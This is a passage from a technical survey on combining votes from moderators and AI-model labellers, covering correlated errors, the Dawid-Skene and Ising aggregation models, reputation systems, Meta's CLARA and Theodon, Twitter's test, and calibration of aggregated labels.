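For a very large group of equally accurate voters, this guarantee becomes (p − 1/2)² / ((p − 1/2)² + ρp(1 − p)). It rises to 1 if the correlation shrinks to zero as the group grows, so Condorcet's conclusion can still hold when votes are somewhat dependent. For voters who are right 85% of the time, the formula guarantees that a large group will beat a single voter only if ρ is below 0.17. In the opinion-leader model, a large group repeats the leader's verdict when the correlation is above the same threshold, 0.17.

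The guarantee is a conservative minimum for the majority's accuracy. If three independent labellers are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, but the guaranteed minimum is only 74%. The minimum rises when correlations between labellers are negative, because labellers who err on different items can correct one another.

### Models that use the pattern of agreement

If a service knows how its labellers' votes depend on one another, it can do better than count them. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Let v be 1 for a labeller who votes "violating" and 0 for one who votes "harmless". For each true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

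exp(Σ h_j v_j + Σ W_jk v_j v_k)

Here h_j describes labeller j's own tendency to vote "violating". W_jk describes how the votes of labellers j and k depend on each other, and the second sum runs over all pairs. A positive W makes two labellers more likely to vote "violating" together, and a negative W makes that less likely. If every W is zero, the labellers are independent. If the W values are the same for violating and harmless items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights corrected for the dependence. If the W values differ, agreement between two particular labellers is also evidence about the item.

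Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three labellers and two equally likely labels, 0 and 1. Labellers 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, and labeller 2 tends to differ from them. On one item the votes are 0, 1, 1. A calculation that uses the correct error rates for each labeller but assumes they make mistakes independently gives a 96.8% chance that the true label is 1. The correct figure is 3.8%, because labellers 1 and 3 disagree and labellers 2 and 3 agree, which almost never happens when the true label is 1.

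The example shows that assuming independence can reverse a confident verdict, but it is an extreme case. Labellers 1 and 3 vote for the wrong label most of the time, and this set of votes occurs on only one item in 400. Across all possible sets of votes, assuming independence raises the error rate from 13.8% to 16.2%.

The paper also proves that the loss can persist however many labellers a service adds, even if each is better than chance. In its example, labellers tend to vote together on violating items. A large majority usually votes "violating", but on a fixed share of these items an equally large majority votes "harmless". On items that really are harmless, the majority for "harmless" is smaller. A rule that assumes independence takes the larger "harmless" majority as strong evidence that the item is harmless. If half of all items violate and a large majority wrongly votes "harmless"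 on a fifth of those, the rule mislabels a tenth of all items, however large the panel. The best rule makes almost no errors, because it treats a very lopsided vote in either direction as a sign of a violation. Using it would mean removing posts that nearly every labeller had called harmless, so a moderation service would first need very good evidence about its labellers.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used six AI models to label three datasets, then fitted the aggregation models without using the true labels. The table gives the share of items each method labelled correctly.

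| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, same pulls for both labels | Ising model, different pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

On toxicity, the full model made a quarter fewer errors than the weighted vote. The "true" label was also a human vote, in which a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. The researchers drew equal numbers of comments from four bands of rater opinion, so about half the comments were toxic and many had divided the raters. The result shows that the model predicts a crowd's verdict better than the weighted vote does, on a mix of comments unlike the mix on a live platform.

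Kohli's results are less encouraging. Weighting the nine models by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. Adjusting the weights for correlation closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from about two votes' worth of information. This does not rule out the gains in the table, because an Ising model with different pulls, which Kohli did not test, also uses information about who agrees with whom.

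### What carries over to people

The mathematics applies to any votes, but the measured correlations are specific to particular AI models. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which would make people considerably more independent than the AI panel. However, Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels from each item's pool of 100, without tracking which person gave which label. The comparison also favours people, because the majority label in the same pool defines the correct answer. A misconception shared by most people would therefore count as correct, both here and in the toxicity results.

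An Ising model would also be hard to fit to a human workforce. Six AI models form only 15 pairs, and every model can label every item. A thousand moderators form 499,500 pairs, and most of those pairs will rarely or never judge the same item. A service could instead estimate one shared influence for each group of moderators with the same language, office or training, but this would ignore differences within the group.

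### What each remedy can remove

Blind review stops cascades by preventing reviewers from copying one another. A service can measure copying by showing earlier verdicts to only some reviewers. But blind review would change nothing in the example with misleading items, because the reviewers there already vote separately. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) describes a more general result by Dietrich and List that if all voters rely on the same few sources, even a huge crowd cannot be more reliable than those sources. Blind review can also withhold useful information. Pivato cites work by Estlund showing that opinion leaders can, under some conditions, make a majority more reliable.

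Varied labellers can remove errors that come from a shared background or shared information. Suppose one of the three reviewers in the example sees the full conversation around each post, and so marks misleading items no more often than other harmless ones. Even if this reviewer's overall error rates are the same as everyone else's, the 3-of-3 rule accepts 127 harmless items instead of 2,008, and its precision rises from 38% to 91%. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree applies the same idea.

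Labellers who look different may still make the same mistakes. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the panel's effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

If a service can identify groups whose members tend to make the same mistakes, it can take a majority vote within each group and then a majority vote across the groups, with each group counting once. Pivato credits Owen (1986) with arguing that this can be more reliable than a direct vote. It would also limit a coordinated campaign to one vote, if the service could identify the campaign's members.

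A check by a different method can find errors that all the labellers share. The checker might be an expert with more context or an investigator who contacts the people involved. Using another AI model to check AI labels is riskier. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because the judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistakes themselves.

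Services often have people check only the items on which labellers disagree, so errors that the labellers share go uncorrected. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, paired each of 4,000 passages from company accounts with five accounting rules, and had three AI models judge whether each of the 20,000 pairs showed compliance. Analysts who could not see the models' answers labelled the 8,837 disputed cases. On those cases, a classifier trained on the analysts' labels and the text scored 14.6 percentage points higher than majority voting on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. But the 11,161 unanimous labels entered the dataset without a human check. About 1,000 of them would be wrong if their error rate matched that of Kohli's unanimous panels, although the tasks are different.

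Checking a random sample of unanimous items can quickly reveal shared mistakes. In the example with misleading items, a service that assumed labellers' mistakes were independent would expect 1% of the items accepted under 3-of-3 to be harmless. An expert who checked 20 of them would find that about 12 were harmless. Missed violations are harder to find this way because they make up only 0.8% of the items labelled harmless, so a check of 1,000 would find about eight.

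## Models that estimate each labeller's reliability

Weighted voting can overturn a majority when one reviewer makes far fewer mistakes than the others. Suppose 20% of the items in a queue violate a rule. Reviewer A has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Reviewers B and C each have a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and all three make their mistakes independently. On one item A votes "harmless", while B and C vote "violating". The majority verdict is "violating", but this combination of votes comes mostly from harmless items. In 1,000 items, the expected numbers with these votes are:

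violating: 200 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9

harmless: 800 × 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 31.4

The probability of a violation is 4.9 / (4.9 + 31.4), or 13.5%.

Taking logarithms of the odds formula turns the same calculation into a points system. The item starts with ln(p / (1 − p)) points, which is −1.39 here. Each "violating" vote adds ln(s / f), and each "harmless" vote adds ln((1 − s) / (1 − f)), which is negative for any reviewer better than chance.

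| | "Violating" vote | "Harmless" vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3.86 | −2.98 |
| B or C | +1.25 | −0.98 |

The item's total is about −1.9. A negative total means the item is more likely harmless than harmful, and converting this total back gives a 13.5% probability that the item is harmful. The gap between a reviewer's two entries, 6.84 for A and 2.23 for B or C, is that reviewer's weight w in the optimal voting rule.

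If a miss and a wrongful removal are equally bad, the best rule here is to follow A every time. Even when only A votes "violating", the probability of a violation is 63%. Following A mislabels 2.6% of items, compared with 5.9% for the majority vote. When B and C agree with A that a post is violating, the probability rises from 63% to 99%, so a service that wants to be very sure before removing a post would still use their votes.

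A labeller who is usually wrong can still be useful if their error rate is known, because a weighted vote can reverse their labels. Singer and colleagues give an upper limit on the error of the best weighted vote, for labellers who are equally accurate on both kinds of item. Adding a labeller who is right with probability a multiplies this limit by 2√(a(1 − a)). This factor is 0.71 for someone who is right either 85% or 15% of the time. It is 1 for someone who guesses at random, so adding them doesn't lower the limit.

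### Learning error rates without known answers

A service usually knows neither the true labels nor each reviewer's error rates, though it could use either one to estimate the other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where clinicians make errors and nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their method starts with a rough guess at the labels, uses it to estimate each clinician's error rates, then uses those rates to work out the likely labels, and repeats the two steps. Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation, or EM.

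Let v_ij be 1 if labeller j voted "violating" on item i and 0 if they voted "harmless". Let T_i be the current estimate of the probability that item i is violating. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (Liu and Wang, 2012) gives the steps for any number of labels. With two labels, they are as follows.

The E-step uses the current prevalence and error rates to calculate the probability for each item:

T_i = pV_i / (pV_i + (1 − p)H_i)

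V_i = Π s_j^v_ij × (1 − s_j)^(1 − v_ij)

H_i = Π f_j^v_ij × (1 − f_j)^(1 − v_ij)

Here V_i is the chance of the observed votes if the item violates policy, and H_i is their chance if it is harmless. Each product runs over the labellers who judged the item.

The M-step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the prevalence and the error rates:

p = Σ T_i / N

s_j = Σ T_i v_ij / Σ T_i

f_j = Σ (1 − T_i) v_ij / Σ (1 − T_i)

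N is the number of items, and the sums for labeller j run over the items j judged. An item with a 54% probability of violating counts as 0.54 of a violating item and 0.46 of a harmless one.

The table below shows the votes that A, B and C would typically cast on 1,000 items. The calculation uses only these votes, not the reviewers' true error rates. It starts by treating the majority verdict as correct.

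| "Violating" votes from | Items | Starting probability | After one E-step | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 94 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| A and either B or C | 84 | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| B and C only | 36 | 100% | 54% | 12% |
| A only | 27 | 0% | 27% | 62% |
| B only or C only | 256 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Nobody | 503 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The majority vote labels 214 items as violating. A marked 178 of these and 27 of the other 786 as violating, so the first estimates of A's sensitivity and false-positive rate are 83% and 3.4%. B and C each have an estimated sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 16%. A already looks better because A is seldom the only one to vote "violating".

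Only B and C marked 36 of the items. In the E-step, the probability that an item is a violation and receives these votes is about 0.214 × 0.168 × 0.804² = 0.0233. The probability that it is harmless and receives them is about 0.786 × 0.966 × 0.163² = 0.0201. The chance that one of these 36 items is a violation is therefore 0.0233 / (0.0233 + 0.0201) = 54%, down from the 100% that the majority verdict implied.

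The next M-step counts these 36 items as 19.3 violations and 16.7 harmless items. This lowers the estimated sensitivity of B and C to 75%, which makes their joint vote weaker evidence. A second E-step gives each of these items a 43% probability of being a violation. The estimates keep changing for dozens of rounds, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure". They settle at a prevalence of 19.7%, with a sensitivity of 95.6% and a false-positive rate of 2.0% for A, and 70.3% and 20.1% for B and C. All of these are within one percentage point of the true values.

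Three reviewers can produce eight combinations of votes. The shares of items that receive each combination must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. That is just enough to determine the method's seven unknown rates, which are the prevalence and two rates for each reviewer. Reviewers don't all have to judge every item, and extending the method to incomplete data is relatively straightforward, according to the manual for the statistics program Stan.

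### When the votes cannot settle the answer

With one vote per item, a service learns only how often each reviewer votes "violating". A reviewer who marks 10% of items could be accurate, or could be wrongly marking harmless items in a queue with few violations. Two votes per item are too few to determine the prevalence of violations and each reviewer's error rates on violating and harmless items, even if the service pairs its reviewers in every combination. The service would need a further assumption, such as that each reviewer is equally accurate on both kinds of item.

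Tanno (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels by Regularized Estimation of Annotator Confusion*, notes that EM methods need a reasonable number of labels per example, which are often too expensive to collect. One alternative is to train a classifier while estimating reliability and use its prediction as another opinion. But if most reviewers misread a certain kind of post, the classifier may learn the same mistake.

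A large dataset can also contain too little information about each person. If 2% of items violate, someone who has reviewed 20 items has a 67% chance of having seen no violations, in which case their votes can't be used to estimate their sensitivity. The Dawid–Skene model can then fit noise in the data. In simulations by Liu and Wang, the model recovered labels best with thousands of items, but its performance deteriorated quickly as the number fell.

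Their remedy is to pull each labeller's estimates towards a common starting value, a technique called shrinkage. With two possible labels, the default starting value counts as five earlier judgements, four of them correct. A reviewer who has caught one of two violations then has an estimated sensitivity of (1 + 4) / (2 + 5), or 71%, instead of 50%. The starting value matters less as the reviewer judges more violations.

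When most labellers are worse than chance, the algorithm fails in a different way, which more data cannot fix. Swapping the true labels "violating" and "harmless" in the example gives a second solution, in which 80% of items violate, A has a sensitivity of 2% and a false-positive rate of 95%, and B and C each have a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 70%. This solution predicts exactly the same votes as the true one. Starting from the majority verdict normally leads to the solution in which most labellers are better than chance. If most are actually worse than chance, perhaps because a hostile group has reversed its votes, the algorithm will converge to the wrong solution and give the honest labellers poor scores.

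The model also relies on conditional independence. Suppose C copies B. The two always agree, and the explanation that best fits the votes is that both are perfect. EM would estimate a prevalence of 30% and give B and C a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero. A, who is actually the best reviewer, would appear to be the worst, with a sensitivity of 45% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

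### Test items with known answers

A service can avoid this circularity by adding test items with known answers to reviewers' ordinary work. In the E-step, it fixes T_i at 1 for a known violation and 0 for a known harmless item. Even a modest number of test items can rule out the mirror-image solution. They can also reveal B and C's errors in the copying example, if the service calculates error rates from the test items alone. The service would still have to avoid counting the copied vote twice.

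Researchers call such items *gold sets*, and they matter most when honest raters may be in the minority. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) studies how to find the best items in a large collection when many raters are unreliable or hostile. Its method requires the organiser to rate some items personally. Raters may fall into two groups that are each internally consistent but disagree with each other, and the organiser can use those personal ratings to choose between them.

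Test items also let a service choose the mix of violating and harmless material. To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the service needs roughly 50 violations per reviewer. In a queue where 2% of items violate, a reviewer would have to judge about 2,500 ordinary items to see 50 violations. Estimating a 5% false-positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless items.

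Liu and Wang describe the practice at a large search engine, where trained judges rated how well web pages matched queries. Most query-page pairs had only one judge, but the company hid a small "monitoring" set in the judges' work and had every judge it was monitoring rate it. An expert "super-judge" supplied the correct ratings. One such set had 48 pairs and 6,008 ratings from 148 judges. The company chose difficult pairs to separate good judges from weak ones, which makes the set useful for ranking and training judges. But error rates on difficult pairs will overstate a judge's errors on ordinary work, so a service should not put those rates directly into the voting formula.

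### Difficult items, careless labellers and shared error patterns

The Dawid–Skene model gives a labeller the same error rates on an obvious threat and on an ambiguous joke. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced GLAD, a model that accounts for item difficulty. A labeller's chance of being right is 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the labeller's ability and β is higher for easier items. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.25. A negative α describes a labeller who tends to give the wrong answer, so the model reverses that person's votes. In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD made about half as many errors as the Dawid–Skene model. However, difficulty in GLAD can only lower a good labeller's accuracy towards 50%, so the model cannot represent a film quotation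 that leads most good moderators to the same wrong answer. GLAD also uses the same ability score whichever label is correct, so it cannot distinguish a cautious reviewer from one who removes too much.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models workers who click through tasks to earn money quickly. On each item, labeller j tries with probability θ_j and gives the correct label. Otherwise, they pick a label out of personal habit, regardless of the item. A moderator who tries on 80% of items and clicks "harmless" on the rest would have a sensitivity of 80% and no false positives. With two labels, θ equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. MACE can leave the least certain items unlabelled. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, leaving out 10% of the items raised accuracy from 93% to 95%. Supplying some known answers helped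 MACE more than it helped majority voting. MACE's main weakness for moderation is that it treats all labels as equally likely before seeing any votes. If 2% of items violate and a labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a single "violating" vote should give a 16% chance of a violation, but MACE gives 90%.

A model can also estimate the error rates of labellers with little history by using data from others who make similar mistakes. Liu and Wang tried giving all judges the same error rates, which needed little data but ignored real differences between them. Shrinkage worked better because it let the rates differ once there was enough evidence. Other researchers group labellers with similar habits, or model confusions common to the whole workforce, such as mistaking harsh criticism for harassment. A model that gives two moderators the same error rates may still treat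 their votes as independent.

### Deciding which users to trust

Users' reliability is harder to estimate than employees', because the platform has not trained them and some of them want to manipulate it. In *Who moderates the moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011) studied how to find abusive posts from the ratings of users whose accuracy is unknown. They show that no method can do better than random guessing without some knowledge of the raters. But if the platform can identify one user who is right more than half the time, their algorithms can detect abuse with an error that falls rapidly towards zero as ratings accumulate.

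The mirror-image problem explains why one trusted user can make such a difference. Suppose the votes leave two opposite sets of labels, one of them correct, and the trusted user is right 60% of the time. If the platform picks whichever set agrees more often with this user's votes on 100 posts, it will choose correctly about 97% of the time. The trusted user therefore needs to label only enough posts to show which set is correct. Ghosh and colleagues also calculated how their algorithms degrade as more users manipulate ratings.

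This method needs "harmless" ratings as well as objections, so ordinary reports are not enough. A platform could collect both by asking a sample of users to judge particular posts, including posts that nobody has reported.

De Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky (2015), in *Reliable Aggregation of Boolean Crowdsourced Tasks*, keep two running totals for each user, α for apparently correct votes and β for apparently wrong ones. The user's reputation is α / (α + β). Keeping both totals lets a platform distinguish a user with four correct votes out of five from one with 400 out of 500. In their simpler "harmonic" algorithm, a vote from a user with reputation r has a weight of 2r − 1, so a user with a reputation of one half has no influence.

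Suppose two users with reputations of 0.9 and 0.6 call an edit vandalism and a third, with a reputation of 0.8, calls it legitimate. The votes for vandalism have a combined weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the vote against has a weight of 0.6. The algorithm starts each side at 1, so the edit's score for vandalism is 2 / (2 + 1.6), or 0.56. It then updates each user's reputation in the same way. The edit's weight in this update is 2 × 0.56 − 1, or about 0.11, so each user gains or loses little from such a doubtful case. This limit matters because in some earlier methods a newcomer could gain a highly trusted user's full standing by agreeing with them once.

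De Alfaro and colleagues tested the approach on 1,927 Wikipedia edits that 677 paid workers had checked for vandalism. With five votes per edit, their more complex algorithm had an error rate only about one percentage point lower than majority voting. The other reputation methods did no better than the majority, and their errors tended to grow with further rounds, apparently because early mistakes about users reinforced themselves. The "true" label was the majority of more than 25 votes, including the five under test, which may have favoured majority voting.

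When violations are rare, a single reputation score can also be high for someone who calls every item harmless. Estimating sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately avoids this, because that person's sensitivity would be zero.

### CLARA and Theodon at Meta

Facebook built a version of the Dawid–Skene model into its review process. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which estimates three kinds of latent (unobserved) variable: how often each type of violation occurs, how accurate each reviewer is on each type, and the true label of every item. It also treats a classifier as an extra reviewer that gives a numerical score instead of a yes or no, and estimates how those scores are distributed among items with each true label. A score that is six times as common among violating items as among harmless ones multiplies the odds of a violation by six, as a reviewer's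 vote with the same ratio would.

EM gives a single best estimate of the error rates. CLARA instead uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws plausible values for the unknown labels and rates. If the draws for an item nearly always agree, the label is fairly certain. The spread of the draws also gives a margin of error for prevalence and each reviewer's performance.

Facebook used that certainty to decide when to ask for another review. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the service wants to be 95% sure of every label. If A reviews an item first and votes "harmless", the label is 98.7% certain and the service can stop. This happens with 79% of items. If B reviews first, neither vote makes the label 95% certain, so every item needs a second review. A fixed two-of-three rule would require at least two reviews in both cases.

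Nguyen and colleagues reported that CLARA, in production, saved up to 20% of all reviews compared with majority voting. That figure is a maximum rather than an average. They also published a curve showing that accuracy rises with the number of reviews, but it was based on simulated true labels and simulated mistakes. The results are therefore good evidence that a large platform can run such a system and reduce its workload, but weaker evidence about how many real posts it labelled correctly.

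CLARA treats the classifier's score as a separate opinion, although reviewers also tend to make more mistakes on items that are difficult for the classifier. Its developers acknowledged this limitation, and Meta (formerly Facebook) addressed it with Theodon, a system described in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022). Theodon replaces each reviewer's fixed error rates with curves that depend on the classifier's score. It estimates the curves with Gaussian processes, which assume that similar scores have similar error rates but do not fix the shape of the curve in advance.

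The change can matter a lot for posts that look bad. Suppose 40% of the items with a certain high score violate, and two reviewers both vote "violating" on one of them. With a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the probability of a violation is 99.5%. But if reviewers have a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 30% on such suspicious items, the probability is only 87%. Using the rates for that score also removes some dependence between reviewers, to the extent that the classifier responds to the same misleading features as they do.

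Theodon suits the way Meta measures prevalence. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of content, so Meta uses a classifier to select more of the likely ones for review. Each item typically gets no more than three labels. GLAD estimates each item's difficulty from disagreement between labellers, but with so few labels per item, Theodon's developers relied on the classifier's score instead. They also started from the assumption that reviewers are right about 80% of the time on both violating and non-violating items. On public datasets of film reviews and music, Theodon predicted true labels 1% to 4% better than the strongest alternatives, by a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. On the small music dataset, a simpler model with fixed error rates gave slightly more realistic probabilities, because Theodon's error-rate curves take more data to estimate than single numbers do.

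Moderators often choose among many reasons for a violation, but the platform only needs to know whether to remove the post. Suppose three reviewers label a post "hate speech", "harassment" and "harmless", so two of the three would remove it. A model that estimates the true label might give these labels probabilities of 35%, 25% and 40%. Choosing the most likely label would leave the post up, even though it has a 60% chance of breaking a rule. The platform should add up the probabilities of all the reasons that lead to removal before it decides.

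A platform could convert every vote to "remove" or "keep" before estimating anyone's reliability. This needs much less data, because a full Dawid–Skene model with ten labels has 90 unknown error rates per reviewer, while a model with two labels has only two. Confusing hate speech with harassment would also no longer lower a reviewer's estimated reliability when both labels lead to removal. But the conversion discards useful detail. If a reviewer is nearly always right about spam and often wrong about threats, their "spam" vote should count for more than their "threat" vote, yet after the conversion both are "remove" votes with the same weight.

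## Tests on data with known answers, and how to spend a labelling budget

A service choosing between majority voting and a reliability model can test both on items whose true labels it knows. It hides those labels, gives each method the same votes, and counts how many labels each gets right. Researchers run this test using simulations or benchmarks. In a simulation, they choose the true labels and error rates, and a computer generates the votes. In a benchmark, people or AI models cast the votes, and the true labels come from another source, such as experts.

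Simulations show how well a method works when its assumptions hold, or when researchers break them in a chosen way, but not how real reviewers err. Benchmarks contain real reviewers' errors, but their "known answers" often come from another vote. In the Wikipedia vandalism test by de Alfaro and colleagues, the answer key even included the votes being tested.

An imperfect answer key can hide large differences between methods. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give an example in which 10% of the answers in the key are wrong. A classifier that is always right would score 90% against this key. So would a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it made every mistake in the key plus an equal number of others. To tell the two apart, a service must know whether the classifier and the key tend to be wrong on the same items. Resnick and colleagues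 also show that a larger panel does not guarantee a better key, because two classifiers can rank correctly when scored against one person's labels but in the wrong order when scored against the majority vote of three people.

### Which methods recover the most labels

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated 12 labellers who voted yes or no on 1,500 items, half of which were truly "yes". Five labellers were experts (85% to 97% accurate), five were mediocre (58% to 72%), and two were no better than chance (35% to 50%). In one variant, all 12 were cautious, with accuracy 10 percentage points lower on "yes" items and 10 points higher on "no" items. The table shows the share of labels each method recovered.

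| Simulated labellers | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ability | 3 | 81% | 88% |
| Mixed ability | 7 | 91% | 97% |
| Mixed ability, cautious | 3 | 79% | 88% |
| Mixed ability, cautious | 7 | 87% | 98% |
| All better than chance | 3 | 85% | 89% |
| All better than chance | 7 | 94% | 97% |

The Dawid–Skene model had its largest advantage over majority vote when labellers were cautious. A cautious labeller with an overall accuracy of 65% catches only 55% of "yes" items, so a majority vote among such labellers misses many of them. The model learns to give a cautious labeller's "yes" more weight than their "no". When every labeller was better than chance, the advantage shrank to about three percentage points.

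These conditions suit the model well. The simulated errors were independent, and with three votes per item each labeller judged about 375 items, half of them "yes". If only 2% of the items had been violations, each labeller would have seen seven or eight of them, too few to estimate sensitivity well.

Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler reliability score from a working system. Each labeller starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the group's verdict and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, up to a maximum of 2. With three votes per item, weighting votes this way did no better than majority voting. Anyone who agrees with the group more than half the time drifts towards the maximum, so experts and mediocre labellers ended up with the same typical weight.

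On real data the choice of method sometimes makes no difference. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) ranked AI systems from human ratings in *STABLEVAL* and checked whether the ranking changed when they left out some of the labellers. In one dataset, labellers rated conversations with two chatbots for abuse and were unanimous on 78% of items. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and a variant of Dawid–Skene that keeps the model's probabilities all produced the same ranking every time, but this was an easy test because there were only two systems to rank. In a dataset of preferences between six language models, labellers were unanimous on only 17% of items. Majority voting gave the least stable rankings there, and the variant gave the most stable. These tests don't show whether the rankings were correct, since a method can repeat the same wrong ranking.

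Paun and colleagues compared Bayesian annotation models in 2018, before large language models became common labellers. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) chose majority voting for a panel of 11 language models, citing earlier findings that it beats more complex models when 10 to 20 labellers are all fairly accurate. The panel's majority came close to the human labels on standard text-sorting tasks, but de-Marcos and colleagues did not run the Dawid–Skene model on the same votes, so they did not test whether majority voting beats a more complex model.

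A model can recover most labels and still give a poor description of how people vote. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) fitted the Dawid–Skene model to two datasets. In one, five dentists each checked the same few thousand X-rays for early tooth decay. In the other, online workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers generated new votes from the fitted model, the vote counts differed from the real ones by more than chance would explain. The only models that passed this test gave each item its own difficulty and each labeller separate error rates for positive and negative items.

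Such a check needs more than three votes on some items. When the same three people vote on every item, the Dawid–Skene model has as many unknown rates as there are numbers to fit, so it can usually fit the data perfectly even if its assumptions are wrong. With five people, there are 31 numbers to fit and only 11 unknown rates, so the check can detect a bad fit.

### Twitter's test on "marginally abusive" posts

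Twitter compared these methods on its own moderation data in *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, 2022). The aim was to train a better classifier for "marginally abusive" tweets, which the company might leave up but not recommend to people who do not follow the author. The training data contained about 380,000 tweets and 1.9 million labels, typically five per tweet.

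The baseline was BERT, a language model, trained on majority labels. Three alternatives estimated each rater's accuracy and used the estimates to produce labels for training BERT. They were Dawid–Skene and two newer weak-supervision methods, Snorkel and FlyingSquid. Two "multi-rater" models instead learned to predict how each rater would label a tweet, then averaged the predictions.

The table shows the area under the precision–sensitivity curve on a random sample of tweets, averaged over three training runs. A perfect classifier would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025 because 2.5% of the test labels are positive.

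| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.689 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.689 |
| Multi-rater, two versions | 0.683 and 0.683 |
| Snorkel | 0.675 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.658 |

Dawid–Skene's lead over majority voting was 0.0005, about a tenth of the typical variation between training runs. Snorkel and FlyingSquid did significantly worse than majority voting. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag suggest that errors in estimating raters' accuracy may have cancelled out the benefit of knowing it.

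The gain therefore did not measurably reduce the number of labels needed. The baseline did about as well with 80% of the training data, so Twitter could apparently have collected some 380,000 fewer labels without using the other methods. This also limits what the test can show, because if a quarter more data makes no difference, slightly cleaner labels may not either. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag note that the other methods might help more when data are scarce. The test labels were also majority votes, so correctly overruling a majority in training would not have improved a method's score.

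Training on the share of raters who called a tweet abusive, instead of a yes-or-no label, slightly raised the score for every method that combined votes before training. The gain was less than 0.5% for majority voting and Dawid–Skene. Han and colleagues likewise recommend training on probabilities, which preserve the difference between a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote.

### Whether a stated 95% is really 95%

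Suppose a service removes a post without further review when its model gives at least a 95% chance of a violation. This relies on the model being *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the labels it gives with 95% confidence are correct. If only 80% are correct, one in five of these removals is a mistake, without any warning to the service.

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested this on 39 datasets with human labels. They sorted the combined labels into bands by stated confidence and compared each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each band:

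ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of items in band b and n is the total. The Dawid–Skene model was overconfident, as were GLAD, which also estimates item difficulty, and CrowdFM, a neural network that its developers trained on synthetic votes. Majority voting was underconfident when its vote share served as its confidence.

The vote share is too low because it measures how accurate individual voters are, rather than how accurate the majority is. In a large crowd whose members are each right 85% of the time, about 85% of votes will be correct, but the majority will be right almost every time. Singer and colleagues prove that in large crowds the vote share is calibrated only if nearly every vote is correct. When violations are rare, the vote share can instead be too high. In the running example, a 2–1 vote for "violating" has a share of 67%, but the item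 has only a 48% chance of being a violation.

The model-based methods treat errors as independent, so they count a mistake that three people share as three pieces of evidence. Singer and colleagues prove that Bayes' rule gives calibrated probabilities when labellers are independent and their true error rates are known, but real services rarely meet either condition.

A service with some known answers can correct much of the overconfidence by *temperature scaling*. For two labels, this replaces the model's odds with

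new odds = old odds^(1/T)

and chooses the T that best fits the known answers. If T is 2, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, so a stated 99% becomes 91%. A label would need an original confidence of 99.7% to pass a 95% threshold. The more likely label stays the same, so the correction affects only how many labels the service accepts without another review. Singer and colleagues also tried averaging each method's probabilities with those of majority voting and Dawid–Skene before scaling, since the two err in opposite directions. The table shows the average calibration error, in percentage points.

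| Method | Uncorrected | Scaled | Averaged, then scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

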